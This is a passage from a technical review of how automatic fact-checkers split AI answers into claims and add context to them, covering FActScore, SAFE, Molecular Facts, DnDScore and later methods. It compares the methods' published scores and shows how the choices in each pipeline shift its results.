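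Replacing a pronoun with the correct name could also lower the score. If the search returns a passage about another man's birth, the verifier may "refute" the claim about "he" because the birthplaces differ. That verdict counts as correct, although it rests on evidence about the wrong person. Naming Elvis in the claim removes this lucky verdict. Park and Zubiaga didn't measure how many of the lost verdicts had been lucky, so some of the apparent damage may be an improvement.

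The gate's results suggest that wrong replacements caused most of the harm. The gate used the rewrite for 46.6% of claims and the original for the rest. Choosing between the two at random should give a score between 20.73 and 22.60, but the gate reached 23.22, so it must have rejected more bad rewrites than good ones. Nobody checked by hand how many of the rejected rewrites had the wrong name. The gate also uses the same entailment model as the verifier, so if the model misinterprets a pronoun in the gate, it may do so again in the verdict.

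All these scores are very low. The three labels are equally common in the test set, so a program that always answered "not enough information" would be right 33.3% of the time. The system was right on 34.9% of the original claims, 34.1% after replacing pronouns and 35.5% with the gate. With the gate, it got about 80 more of the 11,809 claims right than it did with the original wording. The verifier was a small entailment model that was given a single passage of about a hundred words. A stronger model with ten passages might detect a name that doesn't fit, or find evidence about the right person further down the list. The direction of the result is more informative than its size, and the result comes from only one dataset, which also supplied the claims for tuning the gate.

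### Pronouns in AI answers

*ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) tested the same repair on AI answers instead of conversations. Its program extracts short facts from each sentence, in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, and checks them against a document. Because the program reads one sentence at a time, it can produce facts such as "He served as president". For this test, a coreference program called FastCoref replaced pronouns before a rule-based version of the system extracted the facts.

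| Dataset | What the score measures | Original | Pronouns replaced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluEntity | finding false names and phrases (AUROC) | 76.41 | 75.83 | −0.58 |
| PsiloQA | finding false passages (F1) | 65.73 | 65.50 | −0.23 |
| MuSHROOM | finding false passages (F1) | 49.18 | 49.43 | +0.25 |
| ANAH, smaller set | finding false sentences (F1) | 63.78 | 64.98 | +1.20 |
| RAGTruth, smaller set | finding false sentences (F1) | 63.45 | 65.00 | +1.55 |
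| RAGTruth | finding false passages (F1) | 27.87 | 30.92 | +3.05 |

Rykov and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the answers are written. They write that false statements in RAGTruth and ANAH often depend on an earlier sentence. Sentences in HalluEntity and PsiloQA more often name their subject, so replacing pronouns helps less, and some replacements insert the wrong name.

That is plausible, but they don't report how many pronouns each dataset contains or how many replacements were wrong. The two losses are small enough to be due to chance. Replacing pronouns may also help more when a checker has to search the web, since this program already had a document to check against. Rykov and colleagues leave the replacement step off by default.

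## Atomic facts rewritten to stand alone: FActScore, SAFE and Molecular Facts

The programs tested on DialFact had to work out whom pronouns such as "he" referred to. Min and colleagues mostly avoided that problem with FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision. They tested it on biographies and gave the program the subject of each one in advance.

The FActScore paper tested three systems by asking them for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, 183 people in all. The systems were InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two early OpenAI models, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web.

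### How FActScore splits and judges a biography

The program splits the biography into sentences and gives them to InstructGPT one at a time. InstructGPT lists the atomic facts (Min and colleagues' name for atomic claims) in each sentence. Its prompt contains eight worked examples. In four, the sentence begins with "he" or "she" and the facts keep the pronoun, as in "She currently stars in Love and Destiny". The examples therefore teach InstructGPT to keep pronouns. It often could not replace them anyway, because the name is in another sentence.

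For each claim, the program finds five Wikipedia passages. A verifier, such as ChatGPT, receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?"

Users of the software must submit a "topic" with each text, and Min and colleagues specify that this must be the title of the person's Wikipedia page. Lage and Ostermann (2025) report in *OpenFActScore* that the search query combines the topic with the claim, and Min and colleagues accept passages only from that person's page. The verifier therefore compares "She currently stars in Love and Destiny" with five passages about the right woman. Even if the prompt doesn't name her, the passages leave little doubt about who "she" is.

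This works as long as every pronoun refers to the subject of the biography. Suppose a biography of Marie Curie contains the sentences "Her daughter Irène also became a scientist. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1935." The second sentence is true of Irène. But the program looks for evidence on Marie Curie's page, and a verifier that finds only Marie's prizes of 1903 and 1911 will probably reject the claim. If the biography had wrongly dated Irène's prize to 1911, the verifier would probably accept the claim, because Marie won the chemistry prize that year.

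A text about a battle or a company may mention a dozen people, and no single page is enough to determine who "he" is. Texts about things have the same problem. When Hu and colleagues ran FActScore's splitter on a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter plane, one resulting claim was "One factor is its performance in combat situations". The claim doesn't identify the plane or what the factor affects.

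Unresolved references cause few visible errors when the answers being checked are biographies. Min and colleagues inspected 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT, and only two involved a claim that depended on its context. In 21 of the others, the five passages retrieved as evidence contained no direct evidence either way.

### How closely the program matched people

Min and colleagues paid freelancers to check the same biographies by hand. One group corrected InstructGPT's list of facts, and another labelled each fact supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two people labelling the same biography agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which system had written it. One cause of disagreement was that the annotators had different people in mind, Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso.

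The annotators also had context that the program lacked, because they were instructed to read each fact as part of its original sentence. If a sentence says that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize while at the Sorbonne, the fact "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" counts as supported only if she was there when she won. The fact has no unresolved pronoun, but it omits this timing, so a program given only the fact would accept it if she had worked there at any time.

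These are the factual precision scores from people and from the two versions of the program that Min and colleagues recommend:

| Who judged the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Llama 7B with Wikipedia passages and a second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

The second test hides each word of a claim in turn and estimates from Wikipedia how likely that word is. The claim counts as supported only if it passes both tests.

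Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2%, but only when they choose the best version of their scorer for each model that wrote the biographies. The ChatGPT version's scores for ChatGPT's own biographies were 6.8 points too high, and the Llama version's scores for PerplexityAI's were 9.9 points too low. Someone testing a new model wouldn't know which version to trust.

A verifier's overall score can also be close to the human score when many of its verdicts are wrong, because accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one cancel out. When Llama judged PerplexityAI's claims without the second test, its overall score was 0.1 points from the human one. But its F1 score for finding unsupported claims was 51.1 out of 100, compared with 65.8 for ChatGPT. FActScore is therefore better suited to comparing models than to identifying which sentences a reader should distrust.

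Min and colleagues also tried turning each claim into a question and comparing the answer with the claim. This did worse for all three models that wrote the text. When asked for Samuel Oboh's job, the checking model answered "Vice President" instead of "Architect". Both are correct, so the check rejected a true claim. Katherine Ryan's several professions would cause much the same problem.

Checking a biography by hand cost about $4. The program costs about $1 per hundred sentences, or 6 to 10 cents for a biography of the usual length, according to the notes to the code that Min (2023) released. The code also lowers the score of any response with fewer than ten claims, so a model can no longer get 100% for one safe sentence.

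Lage and Ostermann later rebuilt FActScore with open models, using Olmo to split the sentences and Gemma to check the facts. They scored biographies by ten models, and the results correlated at over 0.99 with those from the original ChatGPT and Llama versions, but the scores were much lower. GPT-4's biographies got 73.1% from the ChatGPT version, 59.9% from the Llama version and 50.1% from the rebuilt one. The ten models all date from 2023 or earlier and are long obsolete, but the 23-point spread still matters because it comes from the checkers, not the biographies.

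The rebuilt version is no better at resolving references. Its splitting prompt tells the model not to add new entities, which discourages it from replacing "she" with a name.

### SAFE: rewriting before the search

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't assume that a text is about one person with a Wikipedia page. It has five steps:

1. A language model splits the response into claims.
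2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. It tests whether the claim is relevant to what the user asked.
4. It writes queries for a web search.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE splits an answer into facts, then rewrites each one to stand alone. The rewriting identifies whom a fact is about, which FActScore does with its topic. In the Curie example, it should turn "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1935" into a claim about Irène, so that the search and the verifier both use the right name. If it inserts Marie's name instead, both use the wrong one, as happened with the wrong antecedents in dialogue. Wanner and colleagues found that the order of splitting and rewriting affects the score.

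The relevance test can change a score considerably. FActScore's human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, but the score still counts irrelevant facts in the total, so they lower factual precision just as unsupported facts do. About 15% of PerplexityAI's facts were irrelevant, often because it had copied search results about something else. Excluding them would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

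A relevance test also needs resolved references. When asked for a biography of John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes instead. A checker can recognize that "William Estes is an actor" is about the wrong man, but "He is an actor" would probably pass. So it makes sense for SAFE to rewrite claims before testing their relevance.

All this makes SAFE expensive. *FaStfact* (2025) compares five checkers on a score from 0 to 1 that rewards precision and having enough supported claims. The correct score was 0.792.

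| Checker | Score | Distance from the correct score | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 22,848 |
| FActScore's method with Google Search | 0.919 | 0.127 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 0.195 | 4,480 |

SAFE used six times as many tokens as FActScore's method with Google, and its score was further from the correct one. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token.) The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting. The comparison also comes from the designers of a rival checker, which did best on their own benchmark.

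Song, who designed VeriScore, another rival method, similarly reports in the doctoral thesis *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* that human annotators preferred VeriScore to FActScore and SAFE in 93% of cases.

### True facts about two people with one name

Replacing a pronoun with a name doesn't help if several people have that name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama 2 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on a swimmer and an American football coach of that name. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936, which is true of the swimmer, and died in 1970, which is true of the coach. Every claim has support somewhere in Wikipedia, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it combines two different men.

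Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they gave five models the top five Wikipedia passages from a search and asked for a biography based on them. One biography of the explorer John Hemming starts with his birth in Vancouver, then gives him another Hemming's school and a third Hemming's physics degree.

Their amended score is called D-FActScore, where the D stands for disambiguation. The automatic version works as follows:

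1. GPT-3.5 splits the text into claims.
2. It groups the claims that seem to be about the same person. It has to go by the text alone, like a reader who has never heard of any of them.
3. The program finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. ChatGPT checks the claims in the group against that page and no other.

D-FActScore = claims supported by their own group's page ÷ all claims

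The biography of Hemming reads as if it were about one man, so all its claims form one group and must match a single page. Its score drops from 100% to 71%, as it would if five of its seven claims matched the explorer. A text that clearly describes two people with the same name in turn forms two groups, so its score does not drop.

Three people scored 100 biographies by each of three models, and the program then scored the same texts:

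| Writer | FActScore, people | D-FActScore, people | FActScore, program | D-FActScore, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% |

With human judges, Llama loses 16.4 points and falls from second place to last. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied sentences from the passages, so its individual facts were usually right, but it was worse than Tulu at separating people who share a name. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

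The program finds a much smaller gap between the two scores than people did, at 8.9 points for Llama and 2.4 for ChatGPT, compared with 16.4 and 6.2. Chiang and Lee write in their abstract that four open models have a D-FActScore more than 10% below their FActScore, but in the automatic results for all 500 names, the gaps run from 2.3 to 11.1 points, and only Llama 2 13B exceeds 10. These models are also outdated, but the weakness is in the scoring method, which would miss the same mistake in a newer model's text.

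Chiang and Lee's criticism applies to FActScore as Min and colleagues define it, which accepts support from any page in Wikipedia. The program that Min and colleagues ran checks only one page. Given the title of the swimmer's page, it would probably have rejected the coach's date of death. But someone has to supply that title, and a user who just asks about Dick Hanley hasn't specified which Dick Hanley they mean. D-FActScore also checks only one page, but uses the text to choose it.

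When the passages covered several people with the same name but the biography described only one, that person had the most-viewed page in 45% to 55% of cases. A checker that always assumed the biography was about the most famous one would therefore pick the wrong person about half the time.

Wikipedia also makes the problem easier, because each person has a separate page. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student who isn't on Wikipedia. A checker might find a LinkedIn profile and several lists of publications under the same name, and would first have to work out which belong to the student.

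Checking each claim against the right page doesn't catch a false connection between facts. Chiang and Lee imagine a text that says Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so if the splitter drops "because", the checker finds no error.

### Enough context and no more

D-FActScore leaves the wording of the claims unchanged and restricts the evidence. Gunjal and Durrett do the opposite and add a description to the claim, so that "Ann Jansson" becomes "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". They call the result a molecular fact, because it is slightly larger than an atomic one. It has to meet two criteria:

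- **Decontextuality:** on its own, the claim means what it meant in the response, and it identifies the people, events and places involved.
- **Minimality:** it contains no more added information than that requires.

The first is Choi and colleagues' definition of decontextualization, applied more strictly. A name that would be clear enough for a Wikipedia reader may be too ambiguous here. "George Town", for example, could mean the city in the Cayman Islands or the one in Malaysia.

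Gunjal and Durrett define the second criterion by the evidence. Let *M* be the set of rewrites that meet the first criterion, and let *E(m)* be the set of documents that fully support a rewrite *m*. The best rewrite is the one with the most supporting documents:

*m\** = argmax |*E(m)*|, for *m* in *M*

For example, many pages that mention Jason Martin will show that he was a rugby player, but fewer will show that he once played for the North Queensland Cowboys. Both descriptions identify him, but a verifier is more likely to find support for the first. Nobody can count all the documents that support a rewrite, so the formula is a goal that the prompts only approximate.

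They use GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, in two steps:

1. The model names the main subject of the claim and considers whether it knows of anyone or anything else with that name. If so, it chooses a kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or location. For Charles Osgood it might choose profession. For Julius Robert Oppenheimer it answers "None".
2. The model receives the response and rewrites the claim, using that kind of detail.

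The first step depends on the model's existing knowledge. If that covers only one Jason Martin, the model will leave the name as it is. Gunjal and Durrett also assume that only one name in each claim is ambiguous, so if a claim said that one Dick Hanley coached another, their method would clarify at most one of the two names.

### How too much context hides an error

Suppose a response says that "Blackpink in Your Area" is a compilation album and came out in 2018. A rewriter could turn the second claim, "The album was released in 2018", into "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the year is right but the album isn't a compilation, the rewritten claim fails, and a reader will look for the mistake in the date. If the rewriter adds "compilation" to five claims about the album, that one error can make all five fail.

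To find out how often this could happen, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers to questions on various subjects. They rewrote the claims with SAFE's prompt and with a simple prompt that put fewer limits on added information, then looked for rewrites that contained a second fact from the same response. For these, a language model wrote an article that supported every fact in the response except the added one, and a verifier checked whether the rewrite now failed while the original claim still passed.

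| Stage, as a share of all claims | SAFE's prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite contains another fact, and a suitable article could be written | 8.5% | 23.4% |
| The verifier accepts the original but not the rewrite | 3.9% | 13.4% |
| Gunjal and Durrett judge the extra fact unnecessary | 1.7% | 9.6% |

The last row is the reason for the hand check. Some additions change the verdict because the claim needs them. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" should fail without evidence about the United States, where the rule applies.

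Gunjal and Durrett report an average of 6%, roughly the midpoint between SAFE's 1.7% and the simple prompt's 9.6%. The average isn't very informative because the rate depends so much on the prompt. If the faults occur independently, the chance that a response with 15 claims contains at least one faulty rewrite is about 23% at SAFE's rate and 78% at the simple prompt's rate.

These are also rates of possible harm, because the articles left out exactly the fact that the rewriter had added. A real page about the album would probably mention that it was a compilation. Gunjal and Durrett did not run this test on their own two-step prompt, so the 6% does not measure how molecular facts perform.

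### Results on shared names

Gunjal and Durrett then tested all the rewrites on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. A verifier compared each claim with the pages of everyone who shared the subject's name. Its verdict on a supported claim counted as right only if it found support on the correct person's page.

| Version of the claim | Accuracy | On supported claims | On unsupported claims | Average words |
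|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, not rewritten | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Every kind of rewriting helped, but molecular facts were not the most accurate overall. They did best on unsupported claims, which matter most to a fact-checker. There were only about 116 unsupported claims, so molecular facts beat the simple prompt by just six claims. The verifier still accepted most of the unsupported claims in every version.

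Extra detail causes problems here too. The verifier sometimes found no page supporting a claim that people had marked as supported. Such cases rose from 1.8% of all 726 claims without rewriting to 4.8% with molecular facts, the highest share of the four, although the minimality criterion is supposed to prevent this. But molecular facts also reduced the share of all claims that were supported and matched several namesakes' pages, from 16.2% to 9.2%.

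The main evidence for molecular facts is therefore a small test in which Gunjal and Durrett read rewrites of 25 claims and judged whether each rewrite had the right amount of context.

| Rewritten with | Right amount | Too much | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE's prompt | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Simple prompt | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| The molecular prompt | 52% | 24% | 24% |

SAFE's prompt never added too much to a claim, but it left three quarters of the claims ambiguous, probably because it only fills in a name. A name is enough for most texts, but these names were chosen to be difficult. The molecular prompt got only 13 of the 25 right, though that was twice as many as SAFE's. The people who judged the rewrites had also designed the molecular method.

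A rewriter could choose between the two based on the name. Few claims about Oppenheimer need a description, while any claim about a John Smith probably does. The first step of the molecular prompt is meant to make that choice, but it led to changes in 97% of the claims, so we can't tell from this dataset how well it leaves clear names alone.

### Claim-level scores from AI developers

Some developers now publish scores for single claims. OpenAI did so for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The following figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart about answers to real users' requests:

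| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is useful because a model can lower its error rate by making fewer claims. GPT-5 main gives fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, while GPT-5 thinking gives more and also makes fewer mistakes. Factual precision also counts a trivial slip as heavily as a dangerous one, which the column on major errors partly makes up for.

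OpenAI also reports error rates on FActScore and on LongFact, the question set that Wei and colleagues published with SAFE. On FActScore, five models with web access have error rates of 1.0% to 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without web access, seven models range from 3.7% to 37.7%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. On LongFact's questions about concepts, no model exceeds 5.9% even without web access. The two sets measure rather different things, because FActScore includes biographies of little-known people, which are hard to write from memory.

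The charts alone don't show how the claims were extracted, whether a program resolved their references or which checker judged them. A developer can label a result "FActScore" even after using the 2023 questions with a different checker. Lage and Ostermann's results show that changing the checker can move the score of the same biographies by more than 20 points.

Extraction details also matter more as models improve. In the audit of 410 extracted claims, 3.2% needed the surrounding text to be understood. Those claims hardly affect a comparison when 57% of a model's claims fail, as InstructGPT's did, but they could badly distort a reported error rate of 4.5% if even half of them get the wrong verdict.

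Public rankings offer little help. The *LongFact* leaderboard on LLM Stats lists only one model, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, with a score of 0.980. The page explains that a checker extracts and verifies each claim but doesn't describe how.

The benchmark *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the problem easier by requiring the model to cite a source for each factual statement. It starts conversations from 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and its checker then searches the web for evidence in several rounds. A citation can identify "the study" even when the sentence doesn't, as in Elicit's summaries. But the conversations have several turns, so "he" or "that ruling" may refer to something the model wrote two answers earlier, and a citation won't always show what it was.

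## DnDScore: how the order of splitting and adding context changes the score

SAFE and Molecular Facts both split a response into claims first and then add context to each claim. Splitting should give the verifier one fact at a time, but a claim with added context often contains two or three, and it's unclear which of them the verifier should judge. Wanner and colleagues therefore compared adding context before splitting, after splitting and in the same step. The same biographies scored from 33% to 62%, depending on the method.

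### One sentence about Quentin Tarantino

Their example is a short biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino, who was born in 1963. It correctly calls him an American filmmaker but ends with a false sentence: "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." These are the verdicts on the claims that each method extracts from that sentence:

| Method | He was a director | He worked in 1930s cinema | He was influential | He is an American filmmaker | Precision |
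|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting alone | supported | not supported | supported | no such claim | 2/3 |
| Splitting, then adding context | not supported | not supported | not supported | no such claim | 0/3 |
| Adding context, then splitting | supported | not supported | supported | supported | 3/4 |
| Both at once, scored with DnDScore | supported | not supported | supported | no such claim | 2/3 |

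With splitting alone, only the claim about 1930s cinema fails. The verifier still has to work out who "he" is, and the claim about his influence passes only because the splitter dropped the decade from it.

If the program then adds context, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The decade is also added to the other two claims, so one error makes all three fail. The word "compilation" in the claims about the Blackpink album could do the same.

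If the program adds context first, the sentence begins "Quentin Tarantino, an American filmmaker, was one of". Splitting it then produces an extra true claim, that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. The previous sentence already produces that claim, so the score counts it twice. Suppose a biography has ten sentences with three claims each, and 15 of the 30 claims are true, so its precision is 50%. If adding context gives every sentence the same extra true claim, precision rises to 25/40, or 62.5%, although the biography is no more accurate.

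Wanner and colleagues' own method, DnD, uses a single prompt to split an answer into claims and add context to them. It returns each claim in two versions, one bare and one with context. Their scoring method, DnDScore, gives the verifier both versions but has it check only whether the bare claim is true. The verifier can then use the context to identify "he", and the wrong decade counts against only one claim.

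The added context can still replace the claim it was meant to clarify. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the claim that the astronaut Michael Collins was a test pilot becomes the claim that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11.

### Nine scores for the same biographies

Wanner and colleagues tested the methods on biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models. They used the Molecular Facts prompt to add context in every method except DnD. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model from FActScore then verified each claim against the person's Wikipedia page.

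The last column gives the score after a filter called CORE removed repeated claims. CORE selects the most informative set of claims that don't overlap. It cut the average number of claims per biography from 36–45 to 20–24.

| Claims judged | Context shown with each claim | Score | Score after CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting alone | none | 33.00% | 32.27% |
| Splitting, then adding context | none | 45.97% | 43.51% |
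| Adding context, then splitting | none | 44.60% | 40.89% |
| DnD, bare version | none | 35.92% | 35.43% |
| DnD, version with context | none | 47.70% | 45.70% |
| Splitting alone | the original sentence | 41.53% | 41.38% |
| Splitting alone | the claim with context added | 46.44% | 46.80% |
| DnD, bare version | the version with context | 51.60% | 51.56% |
| Adding context, then splitting | the sentence with context added | 61.51% | 59.18% |

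The first five rows use FActScore and the last four use DnDScore. The biographies were the same in every row, so the 28.5-point spread comes entirely from how the score was measured. That spread is large enough to make a weaker model score higher than a stronger one. GPT-4 gets 51.1% with splitting alone, while Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model, gets 52.8% if the program adds context after splitting. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if the same pipeline produced both.

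Adding context after splitting raised the score by 13 points, although the Tarantino example suggests it should lower it. Wanner and colleagues compared the FActScore verdicts on DnD's two versions of each claim. Adding context changed the verdict from false to true for 16.25% of claims and from true to false for only 3.26%. The second kind of change can happen when an error in the added context makes a true claim false, as in the Tarantino example.

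### Why the score rises

One explanation is that the added context resolves references. The verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim when it named Susan Sarandon. Of the claims whose verdict changed from false to true, 48.5% had a pronoun replaced. Other changes clarified an ambiguous name or description. For example, the verifier rejected "A bit can be abbreviated" but accepted it when the added context specified that a bit was the unit of information in computing.

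These gains may partly reflect a weak verifier, since a stronger model could probably have worked out who "she" was from the Wikipedia page. Wanner and colleagues expect the differences between methods to grow when the verifier has to find its own evidence or when a text is about several people.

The score may also rise because it counts the same true context repeatedly, as in the Tarantino example. Filtering duplicates with CORE gives a rough estimate of this effect. Adding context after splitting raised the score by 13.0 points before filtering and 11.2 after. Adding context first raised it by 11.6 points before filtering and 8.6 after. Repetition therefore seems to explain between an eighth and a quarter of the rise, and possibly more, because CORE missed some duplicates. In one biography of Dr. Dre, it kept several claims that all meant that he was a rapper.

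The score rose from 44.60% to 61.51%, the highest score, when the verifier saw the rewritten sentence as well as the claims (third and last rows of the table). Neither explanation accounts for this increase. Both scores count the same claims, so repeated claims can't explain it, and the program had already added context before it extracted the claims. Some claims may still have needed the rest of the sentence, but the verifier may also have treated the sentence as evidence.

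The wording of the DnDScore prompt makes this quite likely. It introduces the context with "Given the following context" and then asks whether the claim is true. For the Tarantino sentence, that context includes the claim that he worked in 1930s cinema, which is what the verifier is supposed to check. Niwa and colleagues saw a similar effect when they showed small models the whole response. For DnD's claims, switching from FActScore to DnDScore changed 16.50% of verdicts from false to true and only 0.48% from true to false. If context only clarified claims, it should have exposed more false ones, especially in biographies by weak models.

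The difference in scores may also have a simpler cause. The FActScore runs included the Llama version's extra hidden-word test, which claims have to pass. Wanner and colleagues say that DnDScore uses the same Llama model but don't say whether they kept this test. Dropping it could only raise the score.

### A higher score may not be more accurate

Wanner and colleagues had no human verdicts on these biographies, so they could not tell which of the nine scores was closest to the truth. Their full results show some changes in the ranking of the 12 models, although they write that it stays the same under every method. In the setting with the highest average, ChatGPT falls from second place to fourth, scoring 69.6% to InstructGPT's 70.2%. Min and colleagues' human annotators had put ChatGPT almost 16 points ahead of InstructGPT. The biographies may have differed, but a method that removes such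 a large gap is probably accepting too many false claims.

One of the paper's successful examples also contains an error. The verifier rejected the claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family, then accepted it after the rewriter described him as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. The original claim is true, but Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the verifier reached the right verdict by accepting a partly false sentence.

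DnDScore is designed to tolerate such errors in the context. In one case, the rewriter gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name, which led FActScore to reject the true claim that he had begun his wrestling career. DnDScore accepted the claim because it checked only the bare claim. Wanner and colleagues found this pattern in about 3% of cases.

In the one human check, an annotator compared 100 claims with the source documents without seeing the program's verdicts. But the claims came from a different kind of text, the LFQA dataset, which contains answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Scores on that dataset ranged from 68.9% with splitting alone to 90.8% with DnD and DnDScore.

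| | Verdict agreed with the annotator's | Claim contained enough information to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim, FActScore | 16% | 54% |
| Claim with context, FActScore | 77% | 88% |
| Both versions, DnDScore | 76% | not applicable |

This is good evidence that adding context corrected more verdicts than it made wrong in this sample. But the sample contained only claims whose FActScore verdict had changed when context was added, so it can't show how accurate the overall scores are. It leaves out every false claim that the verifier accepted both with and without the added context. It also gives no reason to prefer DnDScore to checking the rewritten claims with FActScore, which agreed with the annotator just as often.

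### TriQua: one fact with separate qualifiers

Three systems from August 2026 deal with the conflict between splitting and context in different ways. *TriQua* keeps context attached to a fact but scores it separately. It represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and adds qualifiers such as a date or place where the fact needs them. For example, a sentence about France's population in 2026 becomes:

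- France, has population of, 64.5 million
- time: 2026
- excludes: overseas departments

The search and the verifier use all three parts together, but each part counts as one unit in the score. If only the year is wrong, the score is 2/3 instead of zero. The Tarantino sentence could become a triple about his influence as a director, with "1930s cinema" as a qualifier. Only the qualifier would then be wrong.

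The program also counts a repeated unit only once. If a footballer won two trophies with Corinthians, both facts carry the qualifier that he played for that club, but the program counts that qualifier once. This keeps at least exact repetitions from inflating the score, as they can when context is added before splitting.

TriQua's scores, unlike the nine above, can be compared with human scores. On 157 of ChatGPT's biographies, TriQua's score differed from the human score by an average of 8.2 percentage points, versus 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers. TriQua's average difference rose to 8.5 points when it counted repeated units separately and to 9.2 when it scored each fact as a whole. These improvements are small, but TriQua had the smallest error with all five language models tested.

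TriQua resolves references less reliably than VeriScore. In a test on 200 long answers from LongFact, a language model judged that 95.4% of TriQua's claims could stand alone, compared with 98.0% of VeriScore's. That leaves about 2.3 unclear claims per answer for TriQua and 1.1 for VeriScore. But more of TriQua's claims were faithful to the text (98.5% against 97.0%). A second judge model found the same trade-off. According to *TriQua*, VeriScore sometimes added information that the text didn't contain.

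Checking each qualifier can also make the system too strict. On short claims that came with evidence, one model had an F1 score of 83.5 with TriQua and 87.6 when it checked each claim whole, partly because TriQua failed a claim if any one part was rejected.

### ElementCheck: resolving references but keeping the sentence

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, avoid splitting most sentences at all. Their program works as follows:

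1. A language model reads the question and the whole response, replaces unclear references in each sentence and leaves out sentences that can't be checked.
2. It lists the pairs of things that each sentence connects, such as a person and a prize.
3. If these pairs form one compact network, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole.
4. Otherwise, the verifier judges each pair with the full sentence in view. If some pairs remain undecided, the program rewrites them as claims and searches again.

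The program resolves references while each sentence still has its context, and the verifier always sees the full sentence. Because it gives one verdict per sentence, it doesn't count the same context again for every claim. But a sentence with one false detail, such as the Tarantino sentence, would fail just as an entirely false one would.

Wang and colleagues compared their program, ElementCheck, with DnDScore on sentences from AI answers, using verdicts based on human labels. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the task was only to separate supported sentences from the rest, balanced accuracy was 68.8% for ElementCheck and 68.7% for DnDScore. When the systems also had to distinguish refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, DnDScore did better, with 54.1% against 51.1%. Both systems started from sentences prepared by ElementCheck's first step, so the test doesn't show which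 is better at resolving references.

In another test, ElementCheck used 1,123 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,001 for a method that breaks every sentence into triples. It recognised 87.4% of supported sentences, compared with 60.9% for triples. Both methods did poorly on refuted sentences, with ElementCheck identifying 25.3% and triples 28.6%.

A mistake in the first step can affect the verdict on a whole sentence. The prompt for that step includes an instruction to resolve "he", "this" and similar words, but no instruction for unclear antecedents. The prompt for listing pairs does include an instruction to skip uncertain pairs, but by then the sentence may already contain the wrong name.

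### HallDetect: copying claims word for word

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a checker whose prompt tells a small language model to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it seems wrong. Otherwise the model might correct an error before the verifier sees it, for example by changing Tarantino's "1930s" to "1990s". But the prompt also asks for standalone sentences, and a model can't both copy "He was a director" exactly and make it stand alone.

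HallDetect checks summaries and answers against a supplied document. It divides the document into passages of different lengths, and an entailment model compares each claim with every passage:

score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities may come from different passages. If any claim scores zero or less, the whole response fails.

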